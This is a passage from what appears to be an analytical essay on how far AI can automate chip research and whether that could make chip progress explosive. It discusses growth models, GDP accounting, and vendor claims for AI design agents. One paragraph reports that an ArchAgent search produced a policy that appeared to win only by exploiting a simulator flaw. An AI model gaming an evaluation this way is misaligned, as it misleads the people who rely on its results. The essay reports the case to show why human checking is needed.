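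Thompson and colleagues value each year of progress at $600 billion to $1 trillion in today's money, because the gain recurs every year. This is about 20 times the annual gain, which corresponds to discounting the future at roughly 5 percent a year. They say progress as fast as in the late 1990s would make each year of improvement worth another $200–400 billion. Dividing by 20 gives $10–20 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of output.

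They also estimate that chips 100 times faster would be worth more than $1 trillion, chips with 100 times the transistor density about $100 billion, and chips with 100 times the energy efficiency about $400 billion. All three improvements together would be worth around $10 trillion, more than their separate values combined, because each makes the others more useful.

If the $10 trillion is also a present value, it amounts to about $500 billion a year, or a little under 2 percent of output. In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, chips that did 100 times as many calculations would provide 100 times as much AI labor. If AI did 5 percent of production tasks, output would eventually rise by 26 percent. The two estimates would agree only if AI did about 0.4 percent of those tasks.

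The gap exists because the approaches make different assumptions about what people do with chips. Thompson and colleagues infer value from what buyers paid for better processors, almost all of which ran ordinary software. A 100-fold improvement is also far outside the range of their data, and they say their technology projections are highly uncertain.

### Returns claimed for public chip research

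The Semiconductor Industry Association has used its own estimates to argue for more government money. *Sparking Innovation* (2020) states that each federal dollar spent on semiconductor research has raised GDP by $16.50, and forecasts that tripling spending on chip research and doubling spending on related fields would add $161 billion to GDP and nearly 500,000 jobs by 2029. The association's members would benefit from the spending, and its consultants, Nathan Associates, built the forecast on limited data.

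The consultants ran two regressions. The first finds that 1 percent more federal spending on chip research goes with 0.42 percent more private spending five years later. The second estimates that 1 percent more private chip research raises the output of the whole computer and electronics industry by 0.50 percent. Together, these estimates imply that 10 percent more federal research would raise the industry's output by about 2 percent after five years.

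Each regression has only 17 observations, and the main quantities in both are totals that tend to grow over time, so they can move together without one causing another. Judging by the dates of the other data, the regression uses seven federal figures from before 2003, all of which are extrapolations. The second regression also implies that more spending on chip factories and equipment lowers the industry's output, which suggests that the fit may reflect something other than cause and effect.

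The forecast implies a smaller return than its headline figure of $16.50 per dollar. The larger budget costs $15.6 billion more over five years, so a gain of $161 billion is about $10 for each extra dollar. The appendix on methods doesn't derive the $16.50. The forecast also credits the entire gain to federal spending, although the gain depends on companies paying for additional research.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also makes an arithmetic mistake. It uses Bloom and colleagues' result that private research must double every ten years to maintain the pace of Moore's law, and concludes that federal research must grow 236 percent (100 divided by 0.424). That division works only for small changes. Under the relationship the consultants estimated, doubling private research would require about five times as much federal spending, an increase of more than 400 percent.

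The association calls its forecast conservative because it leaves out the benefits to industries that use electronics. The forecast does omit them, but that doesn't fix the problems with the regressions. Thompson and colleagues make a better case for public funding. If a successor to today's transistors would be worth $1 trillion, a $10 billion investment is attractive even with a 10 percent chance of success. Their argument doesn't require a precise estimate of the return on past spending.

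### AI chips and the gap in GDP

Spending on AI has made chips far more visible in growth figures since 2023. Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half* summarizes a calculation by Harvard economist Jason Furman. Information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

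Furman's figure counts American spending, including on equipment made abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. About three quarters of the cost of an AI data center goes on computer equipment, according to ColoradoBiz, and much of that equipment comes from Asia. US investment in computing equipment has almost tripled since 2023, to around $400 billion a year, but net imports of the same equipment have risen by about as much. In official figures, the chip boom therefore adds almost nothing to US output.

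Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026) shows that this conclusion is wrong. In its example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it inside a server to a US data center for $50,000. Nvidia's US design work created $30,000 of that value. The accounts should show $50,000 of spending, $30,000 of exports and $50,000 of imports, for a net contribution of $30,000. But the chip is already overseas when Nvidia sells it, so it never crosses the US border as an export. The accounts therefore show only the $50,000 of spending and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out.

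The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents don't cover sales of this kind. Taiwan's statisticians also leave out Nvidia's share, as they should, so no country's GDP includes it. Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for example, adds its markup after its phones enter the United States, so US statistics capture it.

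Epoch AI estimates that the error has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Official growth in the latest quarter was 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits continued to grow exponentially, the error would approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028, though this extrapolates one company's recent success more than two years ahead. The error affects measured growth only while the missing amount rises relative to the economy, so if Nvidia's profits leveled off, measured GDP would stay too low but its growth rate would be right.

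The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody records the transactions. Epoch AI estimates it from the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States. The estimate would be too high if some chips enter the country at cost, but it also leaves out some of Nvidia's American expenses, which makes it too low. The profit does appear in gross domestic income, a separate measure that adds up wages, profits and taxes. But that measure also has errors, and in early 2026 it was 0.9 percent below GDP.

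Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a different method. According to Fortune (2025), its economists estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022. Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* reports that only $45 billion of that appeared in the official figures. The economists explained the gap by noting that a chip counts as an ingredient until someone buys the finished product that contains it.

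All these figures describe making and selling AI equipment, not what data centers add to output once they are running. They show that Nvidia earns a great deal, partly because its chips are better and partly because customers have had few alternatives. Growth accounting can measure the data centers' contribution only once the equipment earns income. If investors want a 10 percent return and the equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, $400 billion of it must earn $140 billion a year, or about 0.45 percent of US output, before allowing for older equipment that wears out.

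Another approach is to measure the work that AI does. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, whose results Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes, value US AI production at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that it grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality, with better algorithms contributing more than better chips or new data centers. Growth accounting multiplies AI's share of US output, about 0.8 percent, by its continuous growth rate, which is 330 percent for a 27-fold annual rise. The result is a contribution of more than 2 percentage points a year, about as much as the whole economy has been growing. This assumes that all of the $250 billion is final output and that the quality adjustment matches what users value, and neither assumption is settled.

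### From machines to workers

Until recently, nearly all the gains from chips came through computers that people used. Growth accounting weights computers by their share of income, which Jones and Tonetti put at 3 percent in US private business. At that share, 1 percent more computing raises output by 0.03 percent, or about 0.05 percent once people have built the other machines this makes worthwhile. If chip purchases rise with output, each round of the economic feedback loop produces an increase about a twentieth as large as the one that started it. This helps explain why growth did not accelerate even though chips improved for half a century and added to it every year.

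In the growth models, chips replace workers, and the weight on AI labor is the share of production tasks that AI does. Ten times as much computing raises output by 7 percent if the weight is 3 percent, by 26 percent if it is 10 percent, and by about 100 percent if it is 30 percent. Bottlenecks would make these gains smaller. Historical estimates measure the 3 percent case and provide no evidence about the others. They also don't test the loop in which AI improves the chips it runs on.

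The model leaves out the benefit from ordinary uses of chips, which can be measured from the historical record. The economy would still get this benefit if AI sped up chip research but then replaced few workers elsewhere. Based on Thompson and colleagues' values, a return to the pace of the late 1990s would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Judging by the revival in those years, the gain could be anything up to one point.

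One sign that chips are taking over people's tasks would be a rise in the share of income paid for computing. That share has fallen since the late 1990s. AI investment of $400 billion a year pushes it up, but this spending reflects what buyers expect the chips to earn, which may be more or less than the chips add to output.

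## How much of chip research can AI do now?

The automation share is a free parameter in the growth models. Davidson and colleagues try 5, 15 and 20 percent without claiming that any of these describes the chip industry. Estimating the real share requires working out how much of people's work AI has taken over at each stage of chip development, then weighting the stages by what companies spend on them. For semiconductor research as a whole, the share in late 2026 is probably a few percent, well below the 20 percent at which chip progress becomes explosive in the model.

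Conventional electronic design automation (EDA) software shouldn't count toward the share of chip research that AI can do. "EDA has always been a type of AI, because it automated what people did," the chip design researcher Igor Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. But Moore's law already depended on that software, so estimates of the returns to chip research include its effect. The share should include only work that people would still be doing without recent AI.

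### Choosing how a chip works

Chip architects decide what parts a chip will have and what rules will govern them before anyone designs the circuits. They test their ideas in software simulators, which produce scores that an AI system can try to improve. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Google and the University of California, Berkeley. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program in which language models repeatedly rewrite code and build on the versions that score best.

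Gupta and colleagues used ArchAgent to design replacement policies for the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. A replacement policy is the rule for which data to remove when the cache is full, and a bad choice makes the processor wait for slower memory. In two days, ArchAgent found a policy that let a simulated processor complete 5.3 percent more instructions per clock cycle than the previous best policy on a set of Google's server workloads.

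That contest was fairly easy because human researchers had mostly tuned their policies on another set of programs, SPEC 2006. Google's workloads ran 9.5 percent slower under Mockingjay, the best policy on SPEC 2006, than under the simple rule of discarding whatever the processor used least recently. The previous best policy on Google's workloads, the older SHiP, beat the simple rule by 2.9 percent, while ArchAgent's beat it by 8.2 percent. Gupta and colleagues also scored the final policy on longer runs of the same 11 workloads that had guided the search.

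ArchAgent took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent on SPEC 2006, where people had competed for years. Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor by about the same margin. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier policies how long their work had taken and concluded that ArchAgent had worked three to five times as fast.

People still had to check the results. One early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 percent, but it had exploited a flaw in the simulator that dropped some data instead of writing it to memory, which left the simulated chip with less work. The simulator also doesn't measure how much space a policy would take on a chip or whether it would slow the clock, so people had to judge whether each final design could be built.

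In *ArchAgent v2*, the same group (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave the system the harder task of designing prefetchers, circuits that guess which data a program will need and fetch it early. A chip has several levels of cache, and a change to one prefetcher can cancel out the gains from another, so they split the problem into stages. They also added a check that rejected any design needing too much storage. They followed the rules of a 2026 design contest and tested the result on workloads the system had not seen.

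After about two months, the design beat the contest's winner by 0.3 percent overall. It was 2 percentage points better for a single core with little memory bandwidth, but about 1.5 percent worse when several cores shared the memory. One stage of the search tried more than 12,000 designs. The best design kept improving, although the average one did not. Gonzalez and colleagues say the system is good at combining existing ideas, but that its prefetchers have limited novelty.

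The developers measured these results themselves, but in a public simulator that others can run. The results suggest that AI can do much of the trial and error on a well-defined component when a good simulator is available. People still choose the component, set up the test and check the winning design. Neither study measures how much of an architect's working time this kind of search replaces.

### Writing and checking circuits

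Engineers next write and verify the circuit code, known as register-transfer level (RTL) code. Language models are well suited to this stage because the code resembles software and a simulator can quickly show many mistakes.

Benchmarks are the main source of evidence that doesn't come from companies selling the tools. The older ones, such as *VerilogEval* and *RTLLM*, ask for small circuits like counters and arithmetic units. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) combines these two into 202 tasks, but only 195 of the reference solutions pass both simulation and conversion into logic gates, so a few of a model's failures may come from the test setup.

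Newer benchmarks cover more of the job. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) describes two of them. CVDP has 783 problems in 13 categories of design and verification. ChipBench has 45 problems in writing circuits, 89 in debugging and 132 in writing reference models, which are programs that simulate what a circuit should do so that engineers can check the real circuit against them. In results published in 2025, the best models passed no more than 34 percent of CVDP's code-writing problems at the first attempt. That figure is out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

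Other tests come closer to an engineer's daily work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) lists HWE-Bench, which involves fixing bugs in existing hardware projects, and CLOSER-Bench, which follows a design from specification to layout on a limited budget. Wang concludes that the accuracy of code written in one attempt is no longer a sufficient measure of engineering progress.

A model's benchmark pass rate doesn't show what share of engineers' work it can automate. A model that passes 90 percent of tasks may save little time if an engineer has to find the faulty 10 percent, while one that passes 30 percent may save a lot if simulations reject the failures automatically. Benchmark tasks also come with a finished specification, whereas engineers spend part of their time working out what the specification should say.

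Commercial agents are a test of AI on real chips. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip design software, all launched or expanded AI agents in 2026. In these products, a language model proposes code or a fix, the vendor's conventional tools check it, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) lists the gains these vendors advertise. ETN's *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*, a Finnish trade article, adds a gain from Tenstorrent, a chip company that tried Cadence's agents for three months.

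The last column of the table shows the share of the work AI has taken over, calculated from the time saved. If a task takes 1/k of the time it used to, that share is 1 − 1/k, provided that people worked for all of the original time.

| Work | Claimed gain | Who reported it | Implied share of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verification loop (Cadence, Nvidia deployment) | Five weeks to under a day, or over 40-fold | Cadence | 98 percent |
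| Specification to verified code (Synopsys, March) | 2-fold, up to 5-fold in some cases | Synopsys | 50 percent, up to 80 |
| Time to verified code (Synopsys, July) | Up to 50-fold | Synopsys | up to 98 percent |
| Verification at Altera | About 10-fold in some areas | Altera | 90 percent in those areas |
| Formal verification at Tenstorrent | Up to 4-fold | Tenstorrent | up to 75 percent |
| Writing circuit code at Fujitsu | 10 to 30 percent more output | Fujitsu | 9 to 23 percent |

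All of these figures come from the vendors or their customers, and they are hard to compare. In the two Synopsys rows, the company's typical gain was 2-fold in March, measured against a team working for four to six months, and up to 50-fold in July, measured against its own workflow without agents. Cadence's 40-fold gain is in calendar time. If engineers spent much of those five weeks waiting for simulations or doing other work, AI replaced much less than 98 percent of their labor. Wang warns against comparing or multiplying such speedups, because the tasks, baselines and standards for accepting a result differ.

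Fujitsu's figure is the lowest and may be the most informative, because it describes a customer's ordinary coding rather than a selected best case. Synopsys also reports that debugging time improved by 25 to 40 percent in early evaluations. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD was the only evaluator Synopsys named in July, and AMD has published an endorsement but no analysis.

Companies also rate their agents on five-level scales of autonomy that they define themselves. Cadence announced Level 5, the top of its scale, in June. One of its senior managers then described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and most of the technology as advanced Level 4. Synopsys says people will keep making the crucial approval decisions.

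The most useful study would give AI agents to some teams designing whole chips but not to similar teams, then compare the hours each group spent writing and checking designs and the number of errors that reached the factory. None of the advertised figures comes from such a study. A study by Demirer and colleagues came closer for software by comparing developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers who had not.

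Custom chip projects have a lot of room for improvement. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of them produced a chip that worked correctly the first time a factory made it, and 75 percent ran late. A vendor sponsored the survey, and participants reported their own results. If AI agents make verification faster and better, the 14 percent figure should rise, though a change in the mix of chips could also move it.

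### Laying out the chip

The best-known AI system for chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Good positions keep wires short and avoid crowding. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains that AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one block at a time. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward, but it gets no useful reward until the layout is complete, so it needs many attempts. The reward is a rough estimate of wire length and crowding, because running the full design tools after every attempt would take too long.

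Google has used AlphaChip, its AI system for chip layout, in three generations of its own AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Google DeepMind calls the layouts superhuman, but critics dispute whether AlphaChip beats older methods. Their main alternative is simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early on, it also accepts some that don't, to avoid getting stuck.

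*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the reply by AlphaChip's creators, argues that the critics' first tests did not train the system on other chips beforehand, gave it far less computing power than the original work used, and stopped training too early. It also argues that the test chips did not resemble modern ones.

The critics then ran new tests. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) covers AlphaChip trained from scratch and the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing still did better with much less computing. The defenders had pointed out that Google uses AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, so the critics included a 7-nanometer design with 532 macros. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires and a better overall score on that design too.

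These tests answer the objection about pre-training and weaken the claim that AlphaChip is better than older software. Google's production use shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not how well simulated annealing would have done on the same blocks. That comparison matters for the automation share because, if a decades-old algorithm does the job as well, the layout work AlphaChip took over from people could have been automated without AI.

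Independent tests of layout tools are rare, partly because of the vendors' rules. The critics could publish their scripts for commercial tools only after vendors changed their policies in late 2022.

Synopsys sells DSO.ai, which searches through settings for the company's layout tools. Tom's Hardware reports that customers have sent more than 100 finished designs to factories with its help, and that Synopsys advertises more than three times the productivity and up to 25 percent less power. These figures have the same weakness as those for verification, but the power figure describes a better chip, not only a cheaper design process.

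The newer agents have gained less in layout than in circuit code. A single run of a layout tool can take days or weeks, so an agent gets few chances to learn from its mistakes. Improving timing may take more space or power, so there is often no simple pass or fail, and late mistakes are expensive. Even so, some customers of Cadence's agent for custom and analog circuits, which handles drawing, simulation and layout, report 3- to 10-fold gains in productivity. The chairman of Empyrean, the biggest Chinese maker of design software, told the *South China Morning Post* that its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. Markov gives a more ordinary example. Designing the metal network that supplies power to a chip can involve turning informal descriptions into a precise format, and AI cuts that step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though an engineer must still check the output.

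AI companies are also beginning to design their own chips. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) presents OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as an example of AI in chipmaking. The finished chip alone is weak evidence of how much of the work AI automated. To estimate that share, we would need OpenAI to report how many hours its engineers spent and how many a similar project needs without AI.

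### How much of the research is design

Design accounts for 53 percent of semiconductor research spending, according to a widely cited estimate from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The report uses company accounts for 2019, when the industry spent $92 billion on research. Varas and colleagues attribute 13 percent of that spending to factories, 9 percent to makers of manufacturing equipment, 3 percent to design software and reusable circuit blocks, 3 percent to packaging and testing, and about 1 percent to materials.

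Most of the remainder is pre-competitive research, meaning basic science that companies, universities and governments usually publish. Varas and colleagues put it at 15 to 20 percent, but they had no data for the chip industry and took the figure from what leading countries spend on basic research across all fields. They also put design at 65 percent, which is consistent with the 53 percent figure if the 65 percent leaves out pre-competitive research, since 53 is about 65 percent of the remaining 82.

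The 65 percent figure probably fits the growth model better, because the returns of 5 are based on Bloom and colleagues' count of research by chip companies and equipment makers, which excludes universities and government laboratories. The later estimate by Palma and colleagues, roughly half, also includes software such as the firmware that runs on a chip. AI may automate software development sooner than circuit design, but firmware doesn't increase the number of calculations a chip can perform.

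All these numbers predate the surge in spending on AI chips. Nvidia owns no factories, so its growth has probably raised design's share.

To reach a given share of all chip research through design alone, AI would have to do

share of design work = required share of all research / design's share of spending

If the requirement is 20 percent and design makes up 53 percent of spending, the required share of design work is 0.20 / 0.53, or 38 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of spending and for two values of r found from industry-wide data, the highest and one of the lower ones.

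| Design's share of research spending | r = 7.3 | r = 5 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 40 percent | 57 percent |
| 53 percent | 26 percent | 38 percent | 54 percent |
| 65 percent | 21 percent | 31 percent | 44 percent |

AI would therefore have to do between a fifth and more than half of all design work, even if the work left to people didn't slow down the rest. The uncertainty about r matters more here than the uncertainty about spending.

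### Process technology, lithography and fault detection

AI has made less visible progress on the part of research that makes transistors smaller. In September 2026 Synopsys announced a family of agents that includes one for manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. The manufacturing agent runs simulations of manufacturing steps and individual transistors, which engineers use to narrow down the options before they try them on silicon. It also helps prepare lithography masks. Light blurs the tiny features on a modern chip, so software has to calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print the intended one.

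Synopsys plans to make the agents generally available at the end of 2026 and reports more than 50 customer engagements across the whole family. The performance figures it published with the launch cover circuit code and running costs, but not how much manufacturing research the new agent can do.

Factories have used machine learning for years to sort images of defects and to warn when a machine drifts from its settings. This raises the number of working chips per wafer, which increases computing per dollar by making chips cheaper. But most of this work is routine factory operation, not research, so it adds little to the share of research that AI does. It counts as research when engineers use the same tools to diagnose a new process that doesn't yet work reliably.

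Process research is also harder to automate because simulations replace only some of the experiments. ArchAgent could test thousands of designs because each test ran on a computer. An AI testing how a new material behaves in a full manufacturing process would need a factory to make the wafers. Making a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to Varas and colleagues. Engineers shorten the wait by testing only a few steps at a time, but they still need the machines.

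### Estimating the share today

An estimate for the whole industry has to combine three things: how much of the work AI does at companies that use the new tools, how many companies use them, and how much of all chip research that work represents. Suppose that writing and verifying circuits makes up half of design work, while architecture, layout and testing the finished chip make up the other half. Neither half is a measured figure. The share of all chip research that AI does is then

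0.53 × adoption × (0.5 × share of circuit work + 0.5 × share of other design work)

The low case uses the middle of Fujitsu's range, a 20 percent increase in output, which means AI does about 17 percent of circuit work. In this case, a third of the industry gets this gain and AI does none of the other design work. The high case applies Synopsys's typical 2-fold gain to the whole industry without discounting it, and has AI doing a quarter of the other design work. The middle case is a guess between the two.

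| Case | Circuit work done by AI | Other design work done by AI | Industry using the tools | Share of design | Share of all chip research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 percent | 0 | one third | 3 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Middle | 33 percent | 10 percent | half | 11 percent | 6 percent |
| High | 50 percent | 25 percent | all | 38 percent | 20 percent |

The high case just meets the threshold, but it doesn't describe the industry in 2026. Synopsys had not yet put its newest agents on general sale. Cadence's were still in pilots at several large customers in February, and the company's 2-fold gain covers selected projects. The low case may be too low because it counts no gain from layout systems such as DSO.ai, which customers had used on many finished chips before the agents arrived.

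The calculation also leaves out general-purpose AI in the other 47 percent of research, where engineers at equipment makers and factories write software and analyze data too. If AI did 5 percent of all their work, the total would rise by about 2.4 percentage points, to about 8 percent in the middle case. A range of 2 to 8 percent is therefore reasonable, with the lower half more likely because companies tend to publish their best results. The range includes the 5 percent that Davidson and colleagues assume for chip research in their six-year simulation.

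The share could rise quickly if the advertised gains spread. Full adoption would raise the middle case from 6 to about 11 percent even if the technology didn't improve. Reaching the high case of 20 percent would also require AI to take over much more of the layout and verification work that people now do.

### Cheaper design and better chips

Most of the advertised gains are savings in time. In Tom's Hardware, Borivoje Nikolić, a Berkeley professor who worked on ArchAgent, compares the gains from AI with those from Moore's law. He says companies used smaller transistors either to make an existing product more cheaply or to add features that had been impossible. He expects AI to serve both purposes but says the industry currently focuses on cost.

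If AI takes over 20 percent of the work of a team of 100 engineers, the company can let 20 people go and get the same chip for less money, without advancing the technology, or it can keep them and do 25 percent more work. But the extra work may go into variations on existing products. These cost $20 million to $200 million each to develop, according to Varas and colleagues, compared with more than $1 billion for the most advanced smartphone chips. Variations can still matter, because a chip built for one task does more calculations with the same number of transistors.

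A shortage of engineers makes companies more likely to keep the ones they have. Palma and colleagues counted about 187,000 chip design engineers worldwide in 2021 and forecast that the United States would be short 23,000 by 2030. In the middle case, AI does 11 percent of design work, equivalent to about 20,000 engineers. That would nearly fill the American gap, but AI would then be preventing a slowdown in research more than speeding research up.

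ArchAgent's gains are in the performance of the chip itself, so one can compare them with Moore's law. At 35 percent a year, chips improve by about 0.1 percent a day. The 5.3 percent gain on Google's workloads took two days to find and equals roughly eight weeks of that progress. The 0.9 percent gain on SPEC 2006 took 18 days and equals about nine days of progress, and the 0.3 percent gain in the prefetching contest took two months and equals about three days. So on the problems that people had already worked on intensively, AI found improvements more slowly than the whole industry usually does. A single component can't be expected to match an entire industry, and many such searches could run at the same time. But the comparison also overstates ArchAgent's progress, because it treats a gain on one set of simulated programs as a gain on every program.

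The returns to design research may also be lower than 5, since that estimate is based on transistor counts, which depend mostly on process technology. If the returns were 2.5, AI would need to do about 75 percent of design work, instead of 38 percent, to make chip progress explosive.

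## Do estimates from human researchers hold for AI researchers?

Every estimate of the returns to chip research (r) comes from research done by people. Davidson and colleagues use such an estimate in a model where AI does part of the research, and they list this among the model's limitations. The estimate applies to AI researchers only if r depends on how hard chips are to improve, not on who does the research.

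The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. β measures how much harder chips get to improve as they advance, and it is plausibly the same for AI researchers because it depends mostly on physics and engineering. The parallelization penalty, λ, could be very different for AI researchers because it depends on how well researchers divide up the work and learn from each other. The historical record gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values.

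If human researchers have a λ of 0.75, β is about 0.15. If a workforce made up largely of AI had a λ of 1 and the same β, r would rise to almost 7, and the share of research that AI must do before chip progress becomes explosive would fall from 20 percent to 15 percent. If that workforce had a λ of 0.5, r would fall to 3.4 and the threshold would rise to 29 percent. Nobody has measured λ for human or AI chip researchers.

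### Human talent thins out as a field grows

AI researchers have a clear advantage over human ones because every copy of a model is equally able, whereas an industry that hires more people eventually has to hire less able ones. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labor force working in research tripled. If so, part of the historical fall in research productivity came from this decline in ability, and economists have wrongly attributed it to research getting harder.

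Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. They define researchers as scientists and engineers who report research and development as their work, and use a national survey that follows graduates between jobs. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay. People who move into research earn more than the graduates who stay in other jobs. Both patterns suggest that people who move in or out of research are less able than the average researcher, so expanding the research workforce lowers its average ability. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a reform expanded PhD enrollment in 2002.

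Most of the decline comes from the growth of college education, which brought less able people into the pool of potential researchers. Research still attracted the stronger graduates. This matters for the chip estimate because Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for graduates' pay doesn't correct for a fall in the average ability of graduates as a whole.

A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. Subtracting that from the 6.8 percent annual growth in chip research effort leaves 5.6 percent, which raises r from about 5 to 6.2 and lowers the threshold for automating chip research alone to about 16 percent. For the whole economy, where research effort grew more slowly, Ekerdt and Wu find that the correction multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85.

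The correction for chips favors AI, and its direction is well supported, but its size is uncertain. The survey data begin in 1992, so Ekerdt and Wu extend them backward with census data and an assumption about how ability is distributed. Their figures cover all US research, while the chip estimate covers companies around the world. Chip companies may also have kept hiring from the top of the pool, in which case the average ability of their researchers would have fallen less.

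### More copies and better copies

Individual AI researchers may also improve. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects each running copy, or instance, of an AI system to become more intelligent much faster than people do. This includes improving in "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. Human abilities changed little over the decades covered by the chip estimate, so the historical r contains no information about this kind of gain.

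In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software counts as a larger number of AI workers. Whether a worker can do new kinds of tasks is a separate matter, which the automation share f captures. The difference matters when the elasticity of substitution θ is below 1, because even unlimited AI labor then runs into a ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the ceiling on research capacity at

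human research capacity / (1 − f)^(1/(1−θ))

At a θ of 0.5, the ceiling on research is 11 percent above what human researchers could do alone when the automation share is 5 percent, and four times what they could do alone when it is 50 percent. Adding copies of the same AI only brings research closer to this ceiling, while AI that can take over more tasks raises it. If AI progress mainly makes models cheaper to run, the estimate of r from human researchers probably overstates what AI researchers will achieve. If progress mainly lets models do more kinds of work, the estimate may be too low.

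Sharing results should also be easier for AI researchers. Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs without years of education or months of settling in. Unlike some human researchers, they will presumably not leave to start a rival company. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively.

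### A limit on how many can work at once

Trammell nevertheless thinks that standard growth models greatly overstate what a huge AI workforce could do. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by repeating what it already does. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

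The usual research equation allows for some of this through λ, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With a λ of 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

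Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers work in parallel. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Effective research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can support. He describes three cases.

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit never matters, and the standard result holds.
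2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Growth still explodes, but later.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The research equation can show where chips would fall. Let AI do all chip research, keep λ at 1, β at 0.2 and the starting pace at 35 percent a year, and let the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rise as chip quality to the power p. If the limit holds research back from the start, chip quality H grows at

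0.35 × H^(p − 0.2)

| Increase in useful researchers each time chip quality doubles | p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent or more | 1 or more | Infinite chip quality after 3.6 years |
| 41 percent | 0.5 | Infinite chip quality after 9.5 years |
| 23 percent | 0.3 | Infinite chip quality after 29 years |
| 15 percent | 0.2 | Steady growth of 35 percent a year |
| 7 percent | 0.1 | Growth halves by the time chips are about 1,000 times better |

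In the first row, the limit grows as fast as the AI workforce and has no effect. Because r is high for chip research, the loop continues as long as each doubling of chip quality lets at least 15 percent more researchers work usefully. For software research with an r of 1, any p below 1 would end the explosion. Trammell's argument therefore weakens forecasts based on chips less than those based on software, provided that r for chips is about 5.

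If AI does a quarter of chip research, effort rises only with the fourth root of AI labor, so a limit on total effort would have no effect if p is at least 0.25. But the limit might instead apply to the agents within each automated task, in which case the automation threshold would be 0.2 divided by p, or 40 percent when p is 0.5.

Trammell gives two reasons why a limit exists even when AI does the research. First, some experiments have steps that must happen in order, so more computing lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten them. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find. Both reasons apply to chips. A layout tool can run for days before an agent gets a result, and an advanced wafer takes months to make, so a larger team would mostly wait for the same results.

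Trammell believes that research has so far usually been limited by the amount of research effort, not by the ability to use it in parallel. If he is right, the record of Moore's law can't show where the limit on parallel research lies. He calls its value an important question that researchers have barely studied.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Chip designers rely on checking each other's work, and copies of one model are bad at catching each other's errors. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors in a circuit, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss 1 percent, but two with the same blind spots would still miss 10 percent. Trammell considers correlated biases a severe limitation of current AI. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

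A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of the size. If n researchers estimate the same quantity, such as how much a design change will help, and their errors have a correlation of c, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

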